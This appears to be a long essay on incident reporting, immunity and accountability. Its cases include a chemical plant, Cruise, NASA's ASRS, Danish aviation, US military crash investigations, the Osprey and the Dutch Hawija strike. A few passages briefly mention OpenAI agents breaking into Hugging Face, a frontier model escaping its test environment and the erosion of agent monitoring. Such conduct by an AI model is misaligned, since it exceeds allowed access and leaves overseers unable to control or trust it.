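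| Not yet known | Why nobody restored the alarm (maintenance manager, due in two weeks). Whether other alarms are off (not checked; safety engineer, due tomorrow). |
| Records attached | Maintenance log, entry for the Sunday; handover sheet, line 6; level recorder data, 02:00 to 02:30. |
| Possible causes | The plant has no check that staff restore alarms after maintenance. The operator had not read the handover sheet, which listed the bypass. |
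| Similar events, last three years | Two other alarms left bypassed, found in the maintenance log. Neither led to a spill. |
| What else would the reader want to know? | Other sites use the same alarm and the same maintenance procedure. |
| Signed | The site manager, after reading the records and interviewing the operator and the technician. |
| Corrections | The first report gave only the volume recovered and did not disclose that the alarm was off. |

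This version still includes the operator's mistake, but a regulator reading it would ask about the other alarms first. Other plants could act on it the same day. The company can still slant its list of causes, although the timeline above the list makes that easier to spot.

### Keeping lawyers from taking over

People who have to sign a detailed form will want legal advice, and critics of such forms worry that lawyers will end up writing the reports, slowly and as vaguely as the fields permit. At Cruise, one lawyer thought the November report needn't mention the dragging because a recall notice soon would, but the chief legal officer insisted on including it. Quinn Emanuel, itself a law firm, concluded that lawyers had supervised the reports too little and should take responsibility for them. But legal review alone was no safeguard, since the paralegal had sent his first draft to two senior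 lawyers, one of whom had called the car's movement the biggest issue that same morning.

Regulators can limit the lawyers' role without banning them. They can require a signature only on the reports that follow the first notice. The manager who runs the operation can sign for the facts, while the company's lawyers state its legal position in a separate field. The company should keep every draft so that an inspector can see who removed what. Its communications staff should not have the power to approve reports, which they had at Cruise. The protection for honest mistakes in early notices should also cover the person who signs, unless that person omitted something they knew or failed to make the listed enquiries.

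An evasive answer to a direct question is easier to notice and punish than a gap in a free-form narrative, though a determined lawyer can still answer each field evasively. In the Cruise case, prosecutors could call the first report incomplete because NHTSA's form had specifically asked for post-crash details. Cruise still left those details out when they were most useful, and its employees disagreed about what the form's wording covered. A field that asked "Did the vehicle move again after the collision, and was anyone under it?" would have left them much less room to disagree.

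## Protecting the individuals who report

Even with a good form, the solvent plant can't complete the line about the handover sheet unless the operator admits that he signed it without reading it, and he could lose his job for that. The aviation industry has spent decades trying to get people in his position to talk, and its authorities have added and withdrawn protections often enough to give some evidence of what works.

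### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and survived, according to NASA's *ASRS*. United's new internal reporting programme warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's. The pilots' association AOPA reports in *Secret is safe* that the aviation regulator, the FAA, said it didn't know what to do with United's information.

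The FAA set up its own reporting programme in May 1975 and offered immunity to pilots and controllers who reported promptly. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) states that the programme ran for about a year without result. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they distrusted the FAA, which could suspend their members' licences and which they suspected of manipulating data from an earlier study. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish anyone, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to the summary *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

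Both programmes offered immunity, so the change in who received the reports probably explains much of the difference. But NASA's involvement also brought a stronger promise of anonymity, and the pilots' and controllers' organisations now urged their members to take part.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA on a form that includes a strip with her name and contact details. NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident and, if it does, pass it to the authorities with her name attached. Otherwise an analyst reads it and may phone her with questions. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy, then deletes anything in the report that could identify her or anyone else involved. Airports can appear in the database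 as "ZZZ". If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA as soon as it has removed the names.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for a pilot's report, and its rules forbid using the report against her. However, a controller may have seen the same mistake on radar, and the FAA can act on that. She can then use the stamped strip from her report to claim a waiver of the penalty. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she proves that she filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been "inadvertent and not deliberate", and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to fly. She also qualifies only if the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years.

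In the model of self-reporting described earlier, an offender who stays silent faces an expected penalty equal to the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Filing with NASA doesn't change the pilot's chance of detection, because the FAA never sees her report, and if she qualifies, the FAA waives the penalty. A pilot who qualifies is therefore better off filing, however unlikely detection is. A company that confesses to its regulator can't get the same benefit, because its confession makes detection certain. The waiver binds only the FAA, though, so the pilot's airline could still discipline her if it learned of the mistake.

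ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). NASA (1996) counted 2,568 in March 1996, including 1,815 from airline pilots. The number has grown partly because filing is easier now that airlines can forward copies of their internal reports electronically.

According to NASA's description of both schemes, NASA is also the independent recipient for the US railways' confidential close-call programme. Each participating railway signs an agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration. Because joining is a choice, any evaluation is complicated by the possibility that railways willing to sign may already treat their staff better than the rest. Comparing each railway's derailments before and after it joined would be fairer than comparing members with non-members. Derailments are also a better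 measure than the number of reports the programme receives, which should rise if it works.

### What happened when protection changed

Pilots could report near collisions to the FAA from 1959, but the FAA acknowledged in a circular that fear of enforcement kept many from doing so. From January 1968 it therefore gave immunity to everyone involved in a reported near collision. It withdrew the immunity at the end of 1971 because later reports had merely confirmed the first year's findings, according to the FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) told pilots that the agency would still encourage reports.

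According to Eisenbraun, reports then "fell dramatically" until there were too few to be useful. But he gives no counts, and he says the immunity ended after about one year when it lasted four. He also relies on a 1979 congressional hearing at which aviation groups were defending the immunity in ASRS. The episode is evidence that withdrawing protection reduced reporting, but it doesn't show by how much.

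In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to release the contents of incident reports under the freedom of information law. Christensen, who worked there, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that by 1998 the authority was receiving half as many reports as in 1996. Accident investigators also stopped giving it supplementary information. Publication could have embarrassed reporters and exposed them to prosecution, so the fall doesn't show which they feared more.

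The Danish parliament then passed a law, in force from August 2001, that made reporting compulsory and protected people who reported. Its terms, described in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), differ from the American ones in several ways.

| | ASRS | Danish law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Compulsory, with a fine for silence |
| Time limit for protection | Ten days | 72 hours |
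| What the reporter avoids | FAA fines and licence suspensions | Prosecution and disciplinary action |
| What the protection excludes | Accidents, crimes, deliberate acts, incompetence, a violation in the previous five years | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |

Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports of aircraft getting closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so nearly all the new reports concerned less serious events. The roughly threefold rise in reports of serious events is a better guide to how much controllers had been leaving out than the rise in the total.

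Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen's figures show an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, so the increase lasted.

Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of immunity. The law made failing to report punishable, and the authority issued lists of reportable events. The air traffic service let controllers file electronically, held briefings and set up a new investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists. Pilots had to report too, so a controller who kept quiet about a near collision risked having the pilot report it, and the controller had immunity only if he also reported it himself.

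There is some evidence that the reports prevented incidents. They showed that private pilots were straying onto runways, often at one airport with a complicated layout. After a campaign that began in autumn 2002, such incidents fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Those counts come from the same reporting system, but total reports held steady, so a general decline in reporting can't explain the fall.

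Prosecution can discourage reporting even if it doesn't lead to punishment. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam when its pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. A court found three controllers partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon reports in FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, thought the case had led to a 50% drop, apparently in incident reports.

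### Evidence from other workplaces

*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) checked the official injury logs of 38 US construction contractors against medical insurance claims for the same workers. It also surveyed employees about safety climate, meaning how seriously they thought their company took safety. Contractors with a poor climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for those with a good one.

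The claims provided a count of injuries that didn't depend on the logs, which few studies have. But the study can't show whether injuries went unlogged because workers were afraid to report them or because managers kept poor records, since a company that neglects safety may neglect its paperwork too. Even contractors with a better safety climate left almost half of their injuries unrecorded, so a good climate doesn't remove the need to check the logs.

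*Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) found that non-fatal accident rates in a group of industrialised countries fell when unemployment rose, while fatal accident rates did not. If recessions made work safer, deaths should have fallen too. The more likely explanation is that workers fear dismissal and hide injuries when they expect to have trouble finding another job. The same reasoning exposed Network Rail's missing injuries, and it has a similar weakness. Recessions also change who is working and what they do, which could affect minor accidents more than fatal ones, and national figures can't show why any particular worker kept quiet.

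Fear isn't the only reason people don't report their mistakes. The Dutch operators who kept diaries thought most of theirs weren't worth reporting, so immunity would have done little to make them report more.

### The 1979 fight over immunity

The most obvious objection to immunity is that it protects people who deserve punishment. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, made this argument in 1979 when he proposed abolishing the ASRS waiver while keeping reports anonymous. At the time, one report protected everybody involved in an incident, including people who hadn't filed. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116.

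He also complained that pilots filed just to protect themselves. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have done something close to a violation.

Eisenbraun recounts the replies to Bond. John Burton, the congressman who chaired the hearings, found that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. He traced another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978, NASA held a report on the incident for only 175. The waiver didn't apply in 21 of these, but FAA staff apparently hadn't realised. This suggests that immunity damaged enforcement less than Bond claimed, though it doesn't show that the remaining cases were harmless.

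The two sides compromised. Since July 1979, only the person who files a report has qualified for the waiver, and that person must prove that they filed. The FAA now finishes its investigation and can record a violation even when it imposes no penalty. At first, reporters also lost the waiver if the FAA had found any violation by them since 1975, but now only findings from the previous five years count. Reporting has grown since the change, which suggests that narrower immunity didn't leave the system with too few reports, as some people had feared. However, easier filing and heavier air traffic make the effect hard to isolate.

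A report filed purely for immunity can still be useful, because a pilot's motive for describing a confusing runway sign doesn't affect whether the sign is confusing. The greater problem is that pilots get the waiver for filing a report, whether or not it is candid. The strip proves that NASA received a report, but the FAA can't check what it contained, and NASA doesn't verify reports either, according to its page *ASRS Database Online*. A pilot could send three vague sentences and keep the waiver. NASA's analysts can phone for more detail only before they return the strip. In 1979 they needed to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. To check further, NASA would have to keep reporters' names, which would weaken the promise that persuades people to write.

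People may also use a protected channel mainly to report others. *Reporting culture*, from the Finnish regulator Traficom, describes this as a typical early stage, before employees trust the system enough to report their own mistakes. A rise in reports therefore doesn't always mean that people are admitting more of their own mistakes.

### Why report counts are not accident rates

After the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA often cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. In *Aviation Safety*, Moore (1987) told Congress that campaigners had obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA later raised its total for 1984 from 299 to 589, and the corrected figures showed near-collision reports rising.

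Even an accurate count of reports can't show on its own whether safety has improved. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme for small operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation said better safety was one possible explanation, but warned that employees might have been reporting less (AIN, 2025).

Reports can also mislead people about where accidents happen. The FAA found that most of the hazardous near misses that pilots reported in 1968 had happened in crowded airspace near large airports. The National Transportation Safety Board studied that year's 38 collisions and found that most had happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Ranking airports by near-miss reports would have missed many of the places where fatal collisions happened.

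NASA accepts that the reports it receives are not a representative sample. They are valuable because they explain why something went wrong, and a few can be enough to do that. Around 1979, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night reported that controllers had directed him over high ground at 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

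### Where just culture draws the line

In a just culture, people are punished for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing but not for honest mistakes. Reason, the psychologist who popularised the idea, argues in a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide that the older "no-blame" approach failed to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly took risks. He estimates that aviation organisations judge only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events to be culpable. Most people should therefore have little to fear from reporting, provided they can tell beforehand whether their actions would be judged culpable.

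In *Ferguson* (1982), a US appeals court held that an act is not "inadvertent" under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) waiver if it results from a purposeful choice. Rotor & Wing International describes the case as the long-standing "gold standard". For example, someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the edge of the table has not, even if they didn't want it to fall.

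This excludes a lot of ordinary carelessness. The operator at the solvent plant didn't intend to miss the bypassed alarm, but he chose to sign the sheet unread, which looks like leaving the cup on the edge. The law firm Shackelford describes a pilot who lost the waiver because his conduct, though not deliberate, wasn't inadvertent. Judges disagree about such cases. In *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, most of the appeals panel overturned a decision to deny a pilot the waiver, but Judge Higginson dissented on that point.

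Drawing the line at gross negligence, as Denmark does, would probably protect the operator. The drawback is that some people will escape punishment for choices they knew were careless. A system meant to collect information should probably accept this, because the plant needs to know about carelessness that many people share. If every operator signs the sheet without reading it, disciplining one of them won't make the others read it.

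Excluding accidents is harder to defend as just culture, because protection then depends on luck. The pilot who climbs 400 feet too high keeps her protection if she misses the other aircraft and loses it if she hits it. There are practical reasons for the exclusion. Investigators have less need to offer immunity for reporting a collision, since they will learn of it anyway, and few victims' families would accept a waiver. But the exclusion can encourage what the guide calls "yellow light" rules. Managers expect staff to break these rules, but punish them if an accident follows.

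Someone also has to apply the line to particular cases. The Global Aviation Information Network recommends separating the people who collect reports from those who can discipline the reporter. Denmark's air traffic service keeps reports in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators reveal a name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. Managers may then retrain a controller or withdraw a licence. Officially this is for safety and not punishment, but a controller who could lose his job may not care much about the distinction.

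### Why a company needs something else

The same rules would do much less for the company that owns the plant, because the regulator doesn't control the lawsuits, lost customers and falling share prices that the company fears. NASA warns that legal and financial liability can distort investigations inside a company even when its employees have some immunity, and that companies may suppress safety information that makes them look bad.

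Anonymity works poorly for companies too. Thousands of flights could match a report about an unnamed crew at "ZZZ", but only a handful of companies could have produced a report about a frontier AI model escaping its test environment. Aviation organisations agreed to support ASRS after the FAA arranged for airlines' names and the make and model of aircraft to be removed from the database. That protected companies but hid any pattern of faults in a particular aircraft model.

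The "inadvertent" test also fits companies badly. A pilot can misread an altimeter in a second, but a company that leaves an alarm off for nine days has usually made a series of choices about staffing and checks. The company can also afford to prevent the failure, and full immunity would weaken its incentive to do so. Discounts for self-disclosure reduce the fine, and safety privilege limits some of the company's other legal exposure by barring statements made to a safety inquiry from being used in litigation.

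### Protection for employees of AI developers

A pilot who reports a problem usually describes her own mistake and fears the regulator, while an AI safety researcher is more likely to describe a decision by their employer, which can dismiss them. A waiver of official penalties wouldn't protect the researcher from dismissal, and removing their name may not conceal who wrote the report if few people know the facts.

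California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose dangers. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

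That burden of proof helps employees, because employers rarely write down a retaliatory motive. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of dangers that break no law. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, requiring a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who reported the Medicare intrusion, whose practical effects ministers called minor, might have had trouble meeting that threshold.

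### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside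 safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI disputes this account. It first accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, in a statement that Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In their full statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, they deny that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and say that it was finalising contracts with outside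 safety assessors and remained committed to working with them.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. All three researchers had openly criticised the pace or safety of AI development while working at OpenAI, which fits their account but also shows that OpenAI had tolerated criticism until then. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and an employer may decline to publish evidence against former staff for their sake as well as its own. But OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was. Zvi, a commentator who favours the researchers, points out that it also hasn't said whether it told the researchers what the breach was.

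The dismissals could deter reporting whichever account is true. Someone still at OpenAI who knew exactly what the three had shared could avoid sharing the same kind of information and keep talking to METR. Without that knowledge, it is safest to say as little as possible to any outsider. Wang said the message to colleagues was that those who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

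SB 53 might not have protected the communications at issue, because the recipients it lists do not include outside evaluators such as METR, even those the company has invited in. Korbak's internal warnings could be protected if they met the law's test of danger. If he then showed that the warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to justify the dismissal to a court.

A developer could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an outside investigation starts, what each employee may share with the evaluator and who decides doubtful cases. Staff could then talk freely within those limits, and the developer could point to a specific breach if somebody exceeded them. The developer could also be required to give written reasons to a reviewer outside its management before dismissing anyone who had worked with an evaluator or reported a danger in, say, the past year.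 The reviewer could examine confidential evidence and tell the remaining staff whether it supported the dismissal. This would delay some justified dismissals, but the developer could suspend the person's access to sensitive systems in the meantime.

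## Military reporting: separating the account from the chain of command

A soldier normally reports an incident to the officer one level up, who also writes the soldier's evaluation and may have approved the plan that went wrong. A pilot who reports her own mistake to NASA is writing to people who can't promote or dismiss her. Workers at the solvent plant have supervisors too, but their company answers to a regulator with its own inspectors, while armed forces mostly investigate themselves.

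Suppose a squadron commander sends a crew out for a fourth night running, and the tired pilot misjudges a landing. If she mentions fatigue in her report, she criticises the commander, who rates her. If he forwards the report unchanged, he also criticises the colonel who set the flying schedule and who rates him. "Pilot error" suits both officers and is true but incomplete. The pilot can foresee this before she writes, so she may leave out fatigue without being told to.

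Removing the commander from the reporting line entirely would be dangerous, because he may have to ground other aircraft within minutes. He needs the report, but there should also be other accounts that he doesn't control.

### Reports that everyone knows are false

Officers may file false reports because they are told to do more than they can, as well as from fear of a bad rating. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) argue that US Army officers routinely do so for this reason. An earlier study at the US Army War College had counted 297 days of mandatory training that company commanders had to fit into 256 available days. A captain who admits that his company missed some of the training looks worse than the captains who claim to have finished it, so he has a reason to claim the same. His superior has to report for the whole battalion and has little reason to ask how the captain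 managed it. The false figure then passes up the chain of command unchanged, because correcting it would make each officer along the way look worse.

With repetition, officers stop thinking of this as lying. *Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the study, highlights its description of leaders as "ethically numb". Wong and Gerras blame the military itself for encouraging much of the dishonesty. Their examples include fudging a sergeant's recorded weight and writing off a shipping container of surplus sunglasses.

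Wong and Gerras drew their evidence from discussion groups of officers across the Army, according to *Army's paradox*, a commentary by their War College colleague Allen. Such groups can show how officers explain false reports, but not how many reports are false. Many of the examples concern routine paperwork, where a false entry does less harm than it would after a crash. Wong and Gerras also concede that the same kind of false reporting may happen in most large bureaucracies, so the study doesn't show that armies are worse than hospitals or oil companies.

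Immunity wouldn't remove every cause of bad reporting. If a headquarters sends a detailed incident form to a unit that already makes up its training reports, the unit may well make up the answers on the form too. The headquarters would do better to drop some other requirement first and let commanders write "not done" without a penalty.

### Two investigations of one crash

After a serious aircraft crash, the US armed forces generally run two investigations with separate staff, which partly addresses the problem of rank. The safety investigation looks for the cause to prevent another crash. The legal investigation, which the Air Force calls an accident investigation, gathers evidence for lawsuits, claims, discipline and the public. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, last amended in 2019).

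Suppose a mechanic skipped an inspection and the aircraft later crashed. If he seems reluctant to talk, a safety investigator can promise him confidentiality. Once he admits what he did, the safety board can look for the same shortcut at other bases, but nobody may use his statement to discipline him or to decide a lawsuit. A legal board interviews him separately. According to the Justice Department's 1983 brief in *United States of America v. Weber Aircraft Corporation*, Air Force legal boards at the time received the names of the safety boards' witnesses but not their confidential statements.

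The promise protects the mechanic's statement but not the fact that he skipped the inspection. If he repeats the statement to the legal board, the repeated version is not protected, and the board can also find the gap in the maintenance log.

| | Safety investigation | Legal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Not under oath; some receive a promise of confidentiality | Generally under oath |
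| What it produces | Findings, causes and recommendations | An account of the facts, without recommendations in the Air Force |
| Who can read it | People who need it for safety work; the public may see the factual parts | The public |
| What it gives the other | Wreckage, recorder data and other facts, once investigators release them | No confidential material to give |

Department of Defense rules forbid anyone assigned to the safety investigation of a crash from conducting the legal investigation. Safety investigators may promise a witness confidentiality only when the witness needs it, and they must make each promise explicitly and record it. If they discover that a crime helped cause the crash, they must suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify the authorities.

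The same service conducts both investigations. Unlike a pilot writing to NASA, the mechanic has to trust that its members won't talk to each other, so the legal protection matters a good deal.

### What the courts decided, and on what evidence

In 1956 a B-25 bomber crashed shortly after leaving an airfield in Denver. The only survivor, Jack Machin, sued the company that made the propellers and asked for the Air Force's accident report. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit let the Air Force withhold confidential testimony given by private parties, any conclusions that drew on it, and the service's own deliberations. It did not extend the same protection to the findings of Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage, because the prospect of disclosure wouldn't have inhibited the mechanics. The Secretary of the Air Force then offered an edited version of the mechanics' reports.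 The court replied that a judge should decide which parts were privileged, rather than the official who wanted to withhold them.

*United States v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1984) arose from a 1973 crash. Captain Richard Hoover was severely injured when he ejected from his aircraft, and he sued the makers of the ejection equipment. Two of the companies wanted the statements that he and the airman who had rigged his parachute had given to the safety board, perhaps because Hoover's confidential account might have weakened his case. When they couldn't get the statements through the lawsuit, they filed freedom of information requests. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Air Force could refuse, since otherwise anyone could use such a request to get round the privilege that protected the statements in the lawsuit. But the Court assumed the privilege was valid without deciding the point,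 because the companies had not challenged it.

Samuel Alito, the government's lawyer, who later joined the court, told the justices that Air Force investigators had compared the two sets of statements in hundreds of cases and found that witnesses often gave the safety board valuable information they didn't give the legal board. He likened the legal investigation to a control group.

In principle this is better evidence than most studies of reporting can offer, because it compares what the same person said about the same crash with and without protection. But Alito gave no figures, and the Air Force had made the comparisons itself while defending the privilege. The interviews also differed in more than confidentiality. The safety board had priority in questioning witnesses, so it often heard them when their memories were fresher, and it didn't put them under oath. Justice Rehnquist asked why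 people who had sworn to tell the whole truth would say less. Alito answered that people protect themselves. If he was right, the public report often leaves out material facts that a witness has already told someone else in the same service. An independent reviewer with access to both sets of statements could count how often this happens without publishing anyone's words.

### Secrecy and the V-22 Osprey

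The main objection to safety privilege is that it hides findings from people with a strong claim to them. Families can read the legal report, but they don't learn what the safety board recommended, so they can't check whether the service acted on it. Most members of Congress can't check either, although a 1989 agreement lets the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees read privileged reports during a briefing, without advance copies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025). The House oversight committee first asked for information on the Osprey in December 2023 and later requested the safety reports on all the aircraft's most serious accidents. As of September 2025, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had supplied them.

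Secrecy can also keep lessons from aircraft mechanics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* quotes an Air Force spokesperson admitting that mechanics had never regularly received the training that gives access to privileged findings. The service planned to offer it every year to those who signed a nondisclosure agreement, so mechanics who refused to sign would know less about how to prevent accidents.

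The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, and the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all use it. Four Osprey crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. In one of them, in November 2023, a gearbox failed off the coast of Japan and all eight people on board died. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), testimony for Congress's audit agency, the GAO, recounts that the accident investigation also found that the office managing the Osprey for all three services had not passed on the findings of earlier assessments of gearbox risks. The accident report also blamed the pilot for not landing sooner after a series of warnings. It is impossible to say whether he would have treated the warnings differently had he known about those assessments, but the services lost a chance to change their training and guidance.

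GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reports that the three services held no joint conference on flying the Osprey safely between 2020 and 2025. Of 79 risk assessments since 2010, 34 remained unresolved in June 2025, and the 28 specific to the Osprey had a median age of about nine years. Units had also named a lack of experienced mechanics and aircrew among their top safety issues. The programme office's risk assessment process excluded these concerns because the individual services were responsible for staffing and training. No office with authority over all three services had to deal with the problem the units had reported.

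The Naval Air Systems Command, which runs the programme office, reached a similar conclusion about its own organisation. Its review attributed part of the delay in repairs to the services' different missions, priorities and tolerance of risk (Defense One, 2025). The Pentagon agreed with all five of the GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026.

The Osprey's record is weaker evidence against safety privilege than it first appears. The gearbox assessments were engineering documents, not confidential statements, and the public accident report disclosed the failure to share them. The Pentagon's rules let the services share safety reports with one another for safety purposes. Requiring the programme office to send findings to every unit that flew the aircraft would probably have helped more than weakening confidentiality.

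Defenders of the privilege argue that without it, witnesses would tell the safety board only what they tell the legal board, so the service would learn less and the public would be no better informed. This argument is much more convincing for witness statements than for recommendations. The admiral in charge of the Osprey programme publicly told Congress that he had ordered the replacement of clutches with more than 800 flight hours, and that order identified no witness. Safety centres can already release reports after removing identifying details. Removing those details may not hide who said what after a crash with one survivor, but the service could still publish each recommendation, and whether it had carried it out, for families to read.

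### When a force assesses its own strike

A military has good reasons to find the cause of a crash that kills its own people, but fewer reasons to look for foreign civilians killed by its bombs. After a friendly-fire incident, the US service that suffered most of the losses normally runs the safety investigation, so whoever is in charge has a reason to find the truth. Civilians have no such representative, and the headquarters that approved a strike, or one close to it, often decides whether to believe a claim that the strike killed civilians.

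Aircraft film strikes mainly for battle damage assessment, in which analysts judge whether the bombs destroyed the target. The film may show a collapsed roof but not the family underneath. If staff reject a claim of civilian deaths because their records show no sign of civilians, they treat the limits of the camera as evidence that nobody died.

### The Dutch air strike on Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory run by the Islamic State group in Hawija, northern Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood. The Dutch Ministry of Defence puts the civilian casualties at 70 or more. The MP Kati Piri said in a 2026 debate in the Dutch lower house that 85 civilians had died.

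Senior officials learned about the damage quickly. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongecorrigeerd stenogram*, the uncorrected transcript of a May 2025 debate, records a Socialist Party MP's account of the later inquiry's findings. According to the MP, defence minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert and the ministry's top civil servant watched video of the strike and its effects the day after the strike, and the ministry showed the video again at a briefing on 9 June. Later that month, Hennis-Plasschaert told parliament that as far as anyone knew, Dutch aircraft had caused no civilian casualties.

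| Date | Inside the ministry | What parliament heard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2015 | A Dutch F-16 films the damage in the morning | Nothing about civilian deaths |
| Later in June 2015 | The minister has seen video of the strike | No known civilian casualties from Dutch strikes |
| November 2017 | Prosecutors review the strike using the ministry's files | No detailed account of the strike |
| November 2019 | Journalists have identified the strike as Dutch | A detailed account |
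| January 2025 | An independent inquiry reports without the morning video | The inquiry's findings |
| March 2025 | Staff find the morning video at an air base | The video exists |

The government had some reason for secrecy. Islamic State could have threatened the pilots or their families, and a small country in a coalition can't always release what its allies know. These concerns might have justified refusing to say which country's aircraft had bombed Hawija, but they are a poor reason for telling parliament that no civilian casualties were known.

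The prosecutors' review in 2017 might have corrected the record, but it relied on evidence from the people who had planned or carried out the strike. The Dutch Ministry of Defence later listed what it had given the prosecutors, including the target file, video of the attack, two Dutch reports on the mission, and the American damage assessment and investigations. The video from the following morning is not on the list.

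After journalists exposed the Dutch role in 2019, parliament asked for an independent inquiry. According to the government's response, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2025), the commission under former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager had to establish how the strike came to kill civilians and draw lessons for the future. It reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence that it had little means of checking. According to a parliamentary motion, *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording* (Nordkamp and Van Baarle, 2025), the commission also concluded that ministers had repeatedly given parliament incorrect, incomplete and late information about the type of missions the F-16s flew, how the forces chose to use weapons, and civilian casualties.

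The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija recounts in an addendum to its report that, two months after the report, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* published an article about how a crucial video of the strike had been destroyed. Three days later, the defence minister told parliament that a copy of the morning footage had turned up in a computer system at Leeuwarden air base. The commission (2025) wrote to him that it had learned of this footage from other sources and had repeatedly asked the ministry for it over a year and a half.

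The ministry may have made an honest mistake in not searching the right computer, since the footage was almost ten years old and the Dutch had used weapons more than 2,100 times in the campaign. But this was the campaign's most notorious strike, and an independent inquiry had described the footage when asking for it. The ministry found it only after a newspaper had made its absence a scandal.

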